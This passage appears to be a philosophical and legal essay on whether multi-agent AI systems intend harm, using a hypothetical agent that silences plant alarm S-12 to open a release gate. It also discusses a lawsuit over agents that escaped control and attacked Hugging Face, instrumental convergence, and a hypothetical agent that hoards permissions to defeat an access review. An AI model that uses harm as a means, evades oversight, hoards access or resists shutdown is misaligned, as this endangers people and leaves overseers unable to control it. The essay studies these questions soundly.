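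David Velleman's account seems the most favourable to systems that work through text. He thinks a statement can be an intention, because saying that we will do something can cause us to do it. If I say "I will if you will" and you reply "then I will", our two statements together settle what both of us do. A planner's line is likewise a statement about what to do, and it helps cause the executor's command. But in Velleman's account, statements have this power because the speakers don't want to have spoken falsely, and it is doubtful that anything in a planner or an executor plays the role of that desire.

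### If the calls intend nothing

*Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle's 2025 review of the idea of agency in AI research, describes the Chinese Room, the thought experiment Searle uses to argue that programs don't have intentions. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows instructions in English and produces correct Chinese sentences without understanding them. Searle concludes that handling symbols by rule isn't understanding. He thinks a machine could think only if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

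A well-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man in it doesn't. This is much like saying that an agent system intends something that none of its model calls intends. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

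We can try the same thing with the release system by putting every file and message into the input of one call. That call would have the document about S-12 and might well leave the signal alone. Searle's man produces the same sentences either way, but dividing an agent system into calls can change what it does, whatever we think about understanding. Searle could still reply that one call with everything in its input is only handling more symbols.

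Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology, rather than Searle's argument, to deny that agency is a property of individuals. In their view, people attribute agency to one another, in ways that vary by setting. They cite a study in which some users of a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. They also warn that companies benefit from describing their products as agents, because blame can then fall on the product.

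The warning is fair, and the company in the release example would have an obvious interest in saying that the system intended the harm. But whether the system stops lowering S-12 in a replay test once the gate no longer reads it doesn't depend on whether anyone regards the system as an agent. Timaite and Castelle could accept the result and deny that it shows agency. They would then agree with Dennett about what the system will do but disagree with him about what agency is.

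It is also unclear whether a system's parts need intentions for the system to have one. Alexander and Morley (2021) describe a classical view on which a group's agency derives from the agency of the individuals in it. If that is right and model calls have no intentions, the system has none either. List thinks that agency can run on biological, electronic or social hardware, and that an agent's parts don't generally need to be agents. A person can intend to go to the kitchen for tea, for example, without any single neuron intending it. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can therefore hold that a system has intentions even if none of its calls do.

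Pettit's position is more vulnerable. Some philosophers think a state can be about something definite only if it has the right history, such as one of natural selection or training. Pettit replies that a group's judgements get their definite content from the words its members use. If model calls mean nothing by their words, this reply fails for an agent system. A defender could say that the words get their meaning from what they are connected to. In the executor's command, "S-12" could refer to signal S-12 simply because the command changes that signal.

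### Thermostats, loops and markets

Danley complained that a sense of "intend" loose enough to cover companies would also cover plants and machines. Dennett points out that we could describe even a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. A thermostat is harder to exclude, since describing it as wanting the room warmer helps people who don't know how it works predict what it will do.

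Dennett argues that a thermostat has beliefs only in a minimal sense. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are hardly about heat at all. The more we add to it, such as a way to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, the fewer other jobs would suit it and the more definitely its beliefs would be about heat. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the progression from thermostats to people.

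If S-12 had controlled a lamp in a corridor, every call in the release system would have had the same input and output. The system was therefore little better than a thermostat where alarms were concerned. It was much more sensitive to facts about checks and gates, because changing those would have changed what it read and did. A system can therefore have fairly rich intentions about software and almost none about the plant that the software runs.

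Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, prefers a firmer limit. Under his "unity condition", we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this brings together cases that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one response cover everything it does, so we don't need to mention what it wants. A thermostat clearly fails the condition too. Another animal gets food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. If these cases share only the fact that the animal can get food and does something likely to get it, we may say that it wants food.

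The shop's retry loop probably fails too. The intentional stance correctly predicts that the loop will stop emptying the queue when that no longer helps, but wrongly predicts that it will unlock a locked queue first. We don't need a desire to explain the changes the loop keeps, because one mechanical rule accounts for all of them: the loop tries again after a fail and keeps the result after a pass. This holds even though the changes can be quite varied and share only that they pass the check, which may look like the unity Bennett requires. The executor inside the loop may still have an intention within a single attempt.

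On Bennett's view, the loop's short history doesn't count against its having intentions. Dennett ties beliefs and desires to what evolution or a designer selected a thing for, but Bennett points out that people explained animals' behaviour by their thoughts and wants for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks these explanations depend on how the animal responds, or would respond, to different environments. This makes intentions different from functions in Millikan's sense, which depend on history.

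Markets raise the same worry on a larger scale. When the price of wheat falls after a good harvest, the aims of buyers and sellers explain the fall, so we don't need to say that the market wanted to clear the surplus. List's case for group agents applies only when we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, so it doesn't support calling this market an agent. A market also doesn't hold itself to its past judgements the way Pettit's political party must. Moen notes that Pettit himself treats talk of what the bond market thinks as metaphor.

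Researchers could test Bennett's condition on the release system by keeping the gate shut for a different reason each time, such as a high signal, a missing signature, a full disk or an expired certificate. If the system's responses have nothing in common except that they tend to open the gate, and no simple rule covers them all, then by Bennett's standard it is fair to say that the system wants the gate open.

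The original system only had to deal with a signal called S-12, so the experiment doesn't show that the system can intend to silence an alarm. To show that, the researchers could build a gate that opens only when the operators hear no alarm, and vary whether the alarm reaches them through a horn, a loudspeaker or a phone. A system that found the right device each time would be responding to the device's role as an alarm.

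## Which part of the system, or which people, should be said to have intended the harm?

Even if the release system can have intentions, it is only one of several things that might have intended to set S-12 low. The others are the executor's call, the session that included it, the agent that assigned the work, the model that all the calls ran on, and the people who built or deployed the system. We can compare these candidates by how much attributing the intention to each would explain, and by whether doing so would lead engineers to a repair that works.

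### Six candidates

Attributing the intention to the executor's call explains the command. The call's input contained a failing check and a signal that made it fail, and its output removed the obstacle. But this doesn't explain why the call had so little information. That depended on the planner's wording, the subagent's short report and the scaffold's rules about what to load.

The executor's session covers more, because it runs from the plan to the release. It explains why the executor asked a subagent about check 7 before changing anything, and why the release followed once the check passed. If the first command had failed, the executor would probably have tried another later in the session, which can't happen within a single call. But the file that links S-12 to check 7 was open only in the subagent's session. A harm that depends on saved notes may also be spread over several sessions,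 like the plan of the woman who forgot why she had written in her diary.

The coordinating agent is more plausibly said to have intended the harm when it knows what the work is for, as the main coordinator on the July message board usually did. In the release example, the planner would have written the same line whatever was keeping the gate shut, so writing it didn't amount to choosing the harmful method.

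The shared model explains behavior that appears in many places at once. If agent systems at fifty companies all changed signals they hadn't looked up, and all ran on one model, the model's training would be the most likely cause. But the same model could also be running in a plant where S-12 controls a lamp, so it can't explain why the command silenced an alarm in this plant.

Attributing the intention to the whole system best explains why the harm would follow the gate if the company moved the alarm to S-15. The weakness of this answer is that the system's boundary is uncertain, which affects more than whether the system knew about the alarm. If the system includes the gate, it was removing an obstacle it had set for itself.

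The people's decisions explain the conditions in which the run began, such as why a release gate read an alarm signal and why an agent could write to it. But none of them wanted the alarm silent. The engineer who knew most about S-12 may have written the document, and may have had nothing to do with the agent system.

| Who or what intended it | Repair this suggests | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
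| Executor's call | Put a line about S-12 in its input | The alarm moves to S-15 and nobody updates the line |
| Executor's session | Make it look up a signal before changing it | A subagent changes the signal in its own session |
| Coordinating agent | Send purposes and limits with every step | Nobody can list the limits for an unknown obstacle |
| Shared model | Train it to be wary of unfamiliar signals | The habit sometimes fails, or the document is out of reach |
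| Whole system | Block writes to plant signals in the scaffold | Some other tool can silence the alarm |
| People | Stop the gate from reading alarm signals | Another check gives a reason for some other harm |

Changing the gate removes the reason for silencing the alarm, whereas the other repairs leave that reason in place and are meant to stop the system from acting on it. A careful company would probably both change the gate and block the writes. People have to make all six repairs, so knowing which part needs changing doesn't settle who ought to do it.

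### Which entity are we talking to?

A simpler form of this problem arises with ordinary chatbots. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what is on the other side of the conversation. He sets aside whether language models have real minds by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has these if Dennett's intentional stance works for it, meaning that we can predict its behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

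Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe four candidates that Chalmers considers:

- The model is the abstract function that a design and a set of weights define.
- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

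Chalmers rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, since one conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a virtual instance to the shopping cart on a website, which is real enough to use even though no single machine has to hold it. Chalmers prefers the thread because a conversation may switch models partway through.

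On the thread view, the release system seems to contain at least three individuals, because neither the executor nor the subagent continues an earlier conversation. The executor's thread is then the best candidate for having intended the low signal. A fork would be harder to classify, because both branches continue from the same past.

Jonathan Birch thinks all four candidates fail. He argues that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue instead that the characters in such conversations can plausibly have minds that persist.

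Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how the models work. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word). Later steps draw on these results through links that carry far more information than the words alone. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 of these links, one for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens.

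However, they exist only within a conversation. A planner and an executor exchange only text, so the evidence Beckmann and Butlin use to defend one mind per conversation counts against one mind for the whole system. The evidence may not support one mind for a whole session either, because once the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, later calls have only the summary to draw on.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider whether a persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant, is one mind wherever a given model adopts it. If so, the planner, executor and subagent might be branches of a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin admit that these branches could hold contradictory beliefs, since they share no memories. Even this view wouldn't show that anything in the release system intended to silence an alarm, because none of the branches had read the document about S-12.

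*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can state its role, its constraints and its goals at different turns without ever having all of them active at one moment. If an engineer asked the release system what S-12 does, it might find the document and answer correctly. If asked whether it may silence an alarm, it might say no. It might still set S-12 low when given the job. We would find it hard to excuse a person who did this, because we expect people to connect two facts they can recall. With an agent system, investigators have to check whether any single input contained both facts.

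### Does the answer depend on why we ask?

Beckmann and Butlin mention two proposals that suggest there may be no single right level at which to count language models. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that we can count them at different levels in different contexts, and Murray Shanahan suggests that what a model's "I" refers to may also vary with context. *The Pando Problem* makes a comparison with Pando, a colony of genetically identical aspens. A forester counting trunks and a geneticist counting organisms would reach very different totals without either being wrong.

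In the release example, the right level would then depend on our purpose. To predict what will happen when the alarm moves to S-15, we should treat the whole system as the agent. To keep the harm from happening again, we should look at the gate and the write access. To decide whom to blame, we should look at the people, since they might have foreseen the danger and can answer for it.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a reason to think that we aren't free to choose what counts as a single agent. It imagines identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a place where Anna is blamed whenever either of them behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, punishing only one of them achieves nothing, because the other carries on and both are content. A court has to treat the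 twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because their goals determine which is correct.

Arbel and colleagues apply the point to Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its models, which it made partly because models sometimes act to avoid shutdown. Preserving the weights could remove a reason for such behaviour if the goals belong to the model, but not if they belong to one conversation or to a group of agents.

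The twins show that some attributions are wrong, but not that one attribution must serve every purpose. When a person silences an alarm to get a release out, that person has the goal, knows what the signal does and gives the command. Prediction, repair and blame all lead to that person, so nobody needs to ask about levels. In the release example, the goal was in the planner's line, the fact about the alarm was in a document, and the command came from the executor. Even with complete logs and a perfect replay, the engineers would still find them in three places. The question "Who intended to silence the alarm?" has no single answer here because it presupposes that all three were in one place.

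This doesn't let anyone pick whichever level is convenient. A prediction is wrong if a replay contradicts it, a repair has failed if the alarm goes silent again, and blame is unfair if the person could neither have known about the danger nor prevented it. A company can't avoid blame by pointing out that attributing the intention to "the system" predicts the harm best. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds that anyone who claims "the AI" intends something needs a hypothesis about which entity that is, though evidence about the intention may help correct the hypothesis.

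### The directing mind of a company

Courts have long faced the same problem with companies. A company acts only through people, so to convict it of a crime that requires intent, a court has to decide whose mind counts as the company's. Under the directing mind rule, the court counts only the minds of people who control the company or some part of its business.

The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Canadian Dredge & Dock Co* (1985). Managers at several dredging companies had rigged bids for public contracts. The companies argued that the managers had acted for their own benefit or against instructions, but the court upheld the convictions. It held that a manager's crime is the company's if the manager was doing work the company had assigned, was not wholly defrauding the company, and committed a crime that at least partly benefited the company or was meant to.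 According to Department of Justice Canada's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2002), the rule covers senior employees who form the "ego" of the company, and the company is generally guilty only if the employee is too.

Looking for one guilty person can miss faults spread across an organisation, as a British prosecution showed. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The captain couldn't see them from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had reported otherwise. Captains had asked for warning lights, but the company hadn't fitted them. A public inquiry found fault at every level of the company, and prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge stopped its trial. He had accepted that a company could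 commit manslaughter, but the prosecution couldn't show that any one person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was guilty, and he wouldn't combine the faults of several people. In 2007 Parliament created an offence that depends on how a company's senior management organises its activities.

Under the rule, the planner is the obvious directing mind of the release system, and the executor may be a second because it had discretion over the checks. Neither had the document about S-12, so neither knew that the signal was an alarm, and so the system didn't know either. The same is true of the company that owns the plant if none of its senior managers knew what S-12 does.

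The rule also makes a company harder to convict if its managers never hear bad news. A scaffold that gives its planner only short, favorable reports would have the same advantage. The captain sailed because he had heard nothing, and a tool that returns "ok" gives the next call about as little information.

### Adding up what everyone knows

American federal courts have been more willing to convict companies, and have sometimes combined what different employees knew. The standard example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by giving a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted at trial, but the bank was convicted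 on 31 counts, and the appeals court upheld the convictions.

The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew, an approach called the collective knowledge doctrine. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting rule, the bank counted as knowing both.

The doctrine seems to fit the release system well. The executor's input and output showed that it was setting S-12 low, the document identified S-12 as the alarm, and together they amount to knowledge that the system was silencing an alarm. But the doctrine adds up what employees know. In the bank's case, somebody knew each fact, whereas here one of the facts came from a document, which isn't an employee.

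The company that owns the plant is a better fit. If the engineer who wrote the document still works there, the company has an employee who knows what S-12 does, even though no model call included the explanation. It is harder to find an employee who knew that S-12 was low. Perhaps nobody did until someone read the log, in which case a court would have to treat the executor as an employee to attribute that knowledge to the company.

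Combining everything the parts of a system know can establish only knowledge, not intention. Suppose one nurse knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and another, who doesn't know this, gives the patient penicillin. Together, the hospital's staff knew that the patient was getting a drug that was dangerous for them. It would be absurd to conclude that the hospital meant to hurt the patient, because nobody took the allergy into account when choosing the drug. Harm is intended only if the relevant fact affected the decision, and adding up separate pieces of knowledge can't show that it did. In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government combine what a contractor's employees knew to prove that the contractor had knowingly made false claims.

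This objection also mattered in the bank's case, where the law punished only wilful failures to report. LexPlug's summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, describes two ways a company can act wilfully: through its employees' collective knowledge, or through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties. Indifference is the more convincing basis, since it concerns how the company ran itself. Investigators at the plant could ask whether engineers had warned about write access, whether an alarm had gone silent before, and whether anyone had considered a rule to protect S-12. A replay test wouldn't help them much, because a company can be indifferent to an alarm whether the alarm's silence was a means or a side effect.

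### A guilty person behind an innocent one

Sometimes one person plans a harm and another unknowingly carries it out. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided not to use it and left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder. Under the doctrine lawyers call innocent agency, someone who commits a crime through a person who isn't responsible for it is as guilty as if they had done it directly.

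An employee who knew what S-12 does could exploit an agent system in the same way, by making check 7 depend on S-12 and then asking for a release in the expectation that the executor would silence the alarm. A court might call the system a tool instead of an innocent agent, but the employee would be guilty either way. The doctrine requires a guilty person at the start, so it doesn't help in the original release example, where the user wanted a release and the engineers wanted a gate that worked.

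### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can deal with AI without deciding whether it has a mind, because legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious. In the law of civil wrongs, a person can intend a harm they didn't want if they knew their act was substantially certain to cause it.

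Gervais and Nay treat intent as serving different purposes in different areas of law. Under their approach, a court would ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the legal rule in question. If so, the court would attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the system, much as it attributes an employee's acts to an employer. The system itself would have no rights or duties. They accept that this is harder in criminal law, where intent also justifies punishment.

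Two experiments tested whether agents behave in ways that courts take as signs of intent. In one, an agent had to build a server program with a login system while dealing with missing software, refused permissions and corrupted settings in the test environment. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They reached agreement every time, and they invented budget ceilings and cost limits that were not in their instructions.

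These results support a claim about goals, but they don't make up for the missing document. The release system would probably do well in the server experiment, since it also kept to its goal and removed what was in the way. A court that inferred intent from persistence would be right that the system meant to open the gate, but it would have no evidence that the system meant to silence an alarm. Claude Code designed and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation, with little human steering, so it would help if someone else repeated them.

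Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are best seen as risky agents without intentions. According to Gervais and Nay, Ayres and Balkin say courts can either ascribe an intention to such agents or hold someone to a standard of behaviour, usually that of a reasonable person. The standard of behaviour seems clearly better for the release example. A court could ask whether a reasonable company would let an agent change plant signals without finding out what the signals do, and it could answer without a theory of what any call meant. Gervais and Nay would reply that some rules depend on intent, and that courts already apply those rules to companies, which also have no minds.

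Arbel and colleagues object that making humans liable won't be enough. They argue that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if courts could punish only Wal-Mart. As agents run for longer with less supervision, their owners will often be unable to predict or prevent what they do, so the law needs a way to influence the agents directly. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, which can hold property and be sued. Its AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to keep it from having to pay damages and to choose their subagents carefully.

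The threat of damages couldn't have deterred the executor in the release example, because nothing in its input suggested that it was doing harm. But that threat might lead an AI manager to require that the documentation be checked before any subagent changes a signal. Damages could have this effect without a court finding that anyone intended the harm.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations,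 and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

The main allegation in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of its loss of control days later, from Hugging Face. These allegations do not depend on anyone at OpenAI having wanted an attack.

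The state also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, and "deliberately" omits or removes protections when it experiments with them. If true, this shows that OpenAI meant to test models without those protections, but not that it meant the models to attack anyone. In the terms used for the two bombers, removing the protections was a means to the company's research, and the attack was at most a foreseen side effect.

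The allegation that OpenAI misled the public comes closest to requiring intent. The state alleges that OpenAI promised close monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own policies. According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. But under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts can find a practice fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to.

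The agents' intentions matter to the case only indirectly. The state refers to "OpenAI's attack" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, so it attributes the attack to the company whatever the agents were thinking. But it also alleges that OpenAI knew its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". In other words, it alleges that the models use harm as a means, which helps it show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that knows its agents will do harm when harm helps them finish a task can expect harm whenever it gives them a task they can't finish honestly.

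*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on misaligned behaviour and that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". This is a weak answer on foreseeability, since a lab can foresee a problem that every lab faces. It better answers the charge that OpenAI behaved unreasonably, if other careful developers also had no reliable way to prevent such an attack.

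A criminal charge of breaking into Hugging Face's computers would be much harder to prove, because such offences usually require someone to have knowingly gone in without permission. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that they had no permission, whereas the executor in the release example had no such information in its input. Under the directing mind rule, what the agents wrote would matter only if someone senior at OpenAI also knew. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, prosecutors would first have to persuade a court that what an agent writes in its reasoning counts as the company's knowledge.

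## Does using harm as a means make an agent system power-seeking?

California alleges that OpenAI's models take destructive actions to finish their tasks, which is different from alleging that they try to gain power.

For an agent system, power consists of resources, access or influence that are useful for many different goals. Examples are money, computing power, passwords and the trust of people who grant permissions. A system is power-seeking if it works to gain or keep these things because they are useful in general, not just because its current task needs them. A burglar who steals one key to take one painting isn't power-seeking in this sense, unlike a burglar who steals every key on the street in case they are useful later.

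In the release example, silencing the alarm opened one gate in one plant. It gave the system no money, passwords or influence, and it would be useless for almost any other goal. Write access to plant signals is a form of power, but the company had granted that before the run began. So a system can use harm as a means without seeking power. A system that openly asks for a bigger budget than its task needs, on the other hand, is seeking power without doing harm.

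### Why very different goals might favour power

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to take over other machines. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because a robot with a different goal would play less chess.

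Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea more generally as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists surviving, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring more resources. For example, a system that calculates digits of pi and one that makes paperclips could both use more computers.

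Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends into the future, and he allows that an agent without easy ways to gain resources, or with equally powerful rivals, may not find it worthwhile to gain more. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random, and found that most of Bostrom's list doesn't follow. For instance, we shouldn't think such an agent more likely than not to choose to gain resources. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* reports Gallow's view that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome.

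One reply to Gallow is that a model of a single choice leaves out the later choices for which power is useful. I think this reads Bostrom correctly, but it makes the argument depend on the system still having its goal when it makes those later choices.

### Which steps need a lasting goal?

| Step in the argument | Does it need one lasting goal? |
|---|---|
| Extra resources would help with the current task | No |
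| Being switched off halfway would prevent success | No |
| Anything left over will help with later tasks | Yes |
| The system must still exist when those tasks arrive | Yes |
| It must still have the same goal then | Yes |

A system with no goal beyond its current task can therefore have a reason to take power during the task, but no reason to hold on to it afterwards. Suppose a system's goal covers *n* future tasks, each task has a chance *p* of needing a certain permission, and having the permission ready saves *b* hours. If keeping it costs *c* hours of paperwork, then keeping it is worthwhile when

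*n* × *p* × *b* > *c*.

For example, if one monthly job in ten needs the permission, and having it saves two hours on that job, a system whose goal covers the next 12 jobs can expect to save 2.4 hours. That justifies half an hour of paperwork. If the system's goal ends with this month's job, *n* is 0 and even a minute of paperwork is too much.

A limited goal doesn't always limit what a system does, so penalties for using resources matter. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Suppose the release system is 99% sure that the release went out properly, and each check would find and fix half of any remaining errors. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.125 and the fourth by about 0.06. The system should stop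 after three checks if the penalty for each is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, but with no penalty it never has a reason to stop.

The goal must also belong to the system as a whole. Omohundro points out that a collective is often irrational because its parts, though individually rational, conflict with each other. If a planner's goal is to get the release out and an executor's goal is only to finish its step, access that one gains may be useless to the other.

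### Where could a lasting goal come from?

Memory is the most obvious source of power-seeking, since saved notes can pass a goal from one session to another. Suppose a hypothetical agent system prepares a company's monthly accounts. In January it loses two days waiting for access to the payroll folder, and it saves the note "Ask for access early, and ask for the widest level". In March it adds "Access from one job is often useful in the next, so don't hand it back". Both notes are accurate. By June the system can read payroll, contracts and the email of the manager who approves permissions. In July the company plans to remove any permission that nobody has used for three months, so the system opens one file in every folder to keep its access. This harms the company by defeating its review, and the system uses that harm as a means of keeping power.

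Every session in this story has the same limited task, but the notes make each one act as if later jobs mattered too. Bostrom suggests that when software agents can copy themselves and swap memories, it may sometimes be better to count them by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. On that view, the monthly sessions could be one agent as long as the notes keep them working towards the same end.

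Delegation does more to spread a goal among agents than to make it last longer. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that a system can protect itself by making copies, or proxy agents that promote its goal, and placing them far apart. It would usually still have reason to preserve itself, because its own commitment to the goal is more certain than theirs. A subagent is a weak version of such a proxy. Its prompt gives it the goal, often without the accompanying limits, but its work normally ends with its final message. It could make the goal last longer only by leaving something behind, such as a note or a program that keeps running.

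A scaffold can also favour power without any session having a lasting goal. Suppose the accounts system has many versions of its notes, and the scaffold copies each version in proportion to how often its jobs finish on time. Versions that advise keeping permissions finish 90% of jobs on time, and the rest finish 80%. Each round of copying multiplies the ratio of versions with the advice to versions without it by 1.125. If 1% of versions contain the advice at the start, about 10% do after 20 rounds and just over half do after 40. The company could stop this by also counting unreturned permissions against a version when deciding how much to copy it.

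### AI as bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a task limited in scope and duration, rather than a single agent with a grand goal. A translation system's only goal is to translate the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent wouldn't give it another. Gathering resources for the long term would only waste effort, so developers who train a system to keep costs down would tend to remove that behaviour. Drexler applies the same reasoning to building new services, which also consists of limited tasks.

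Combining such services doesn't necessarily create one agent either. Some can compete to propose answers while others criticise them, and there is no standard way to combine their goals into one. Drexler still expects economies of AI services to move towards more resources and better technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a word for the way plants grow towards light, and thinks it is a mistake to infer a single will behind them. The spread of the advice to keep permissions is a tropism in this sense.

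The agent systems of 2025 and 2026 partly fit this picture, since they divide work into limited tasks and many of their runs end without leaving anything for a later run to pursue. But a limited task can still lead an agent to try to seize vast resources while the task lasts. Drexler himself recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system could pursue the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning everything available into chess-playing machinery. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had limited tasks, as each had one hacking exercise to finish.

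Drexler also thought that designers could easily prevent AI systems from colluding. He lists five conditions that make collusion easier:

- There are few actors.
- The scheme works even if some refuse to join.
- The actors are alike.
- They decide repeatedly and can see what the others do.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

The large number of July agents should have made collusion harder. But one agent's discovery could help all of them, most ran on the same model, and they could follow one another's work on the message board. OpenAI had intended to isolate them, much as Drexler would advise. The attack therefore shows that the safety of his design depends on barriers that capable agents may get through, though it doesn't refute the design.

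Drexler's update four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, accepts that language models weaken some of the original arguments. Depending on the prompt, they can readily act as an agent with a limited goal or one that plans world conquest, and general agents now look easier to build than he had thought. He still sees no persuasive case for building powerful single agents, and notes that persistent memory and communication between models are optional. However, developers now often include both because they make agents more useful.

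### Plans that people can read

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend a different kind of composite system, the language agent, which calls a model repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking its neighbours for votes.

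Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents that learn goals from rewards. Researchers trained one reward-based agent to open chests in a setting with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys as if they were valuable in themselves. Power could become a goal in the same way, since it is useful for so many tasks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs, because the underlying model understands what keys are for.

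They also doubt that the model could secretly use the agent for its own ends. Nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, and its weights don't change while the agent runs. To follow a long plan, it would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

Later systems only partly fit these claims. The prediction was mostly right for the agent that Arghal and colleagues tested, which usually, but not always, left a useless key alone. The claim that the model has no information that it is controlling an agent no longer holds for coding agents such as Codex, whose prompts describe the tools the model can use.

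Readable memory is still an advantage. When Das and colleagues had another model screen saved notes, harmful goals got through about half as often. But a note like "Ask for the widest level" looks like sensible office advice, and a reviewer would have to see months of notes and permissions together to notice the pattern. Some of what passes between calls, such as the encrypted reasoning that Codex sends back to its model, isn't readable.

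Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on their argument. They begin with Joe Carlsmith's estimates of four probabilities, all on the assumption that people build artificial general intelligence:

- Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power (0.4).
- Some systems then meet inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65).
- This grows until humanity permanently loses power (0.4).
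- That loss is an existential catastrophe (0.95).

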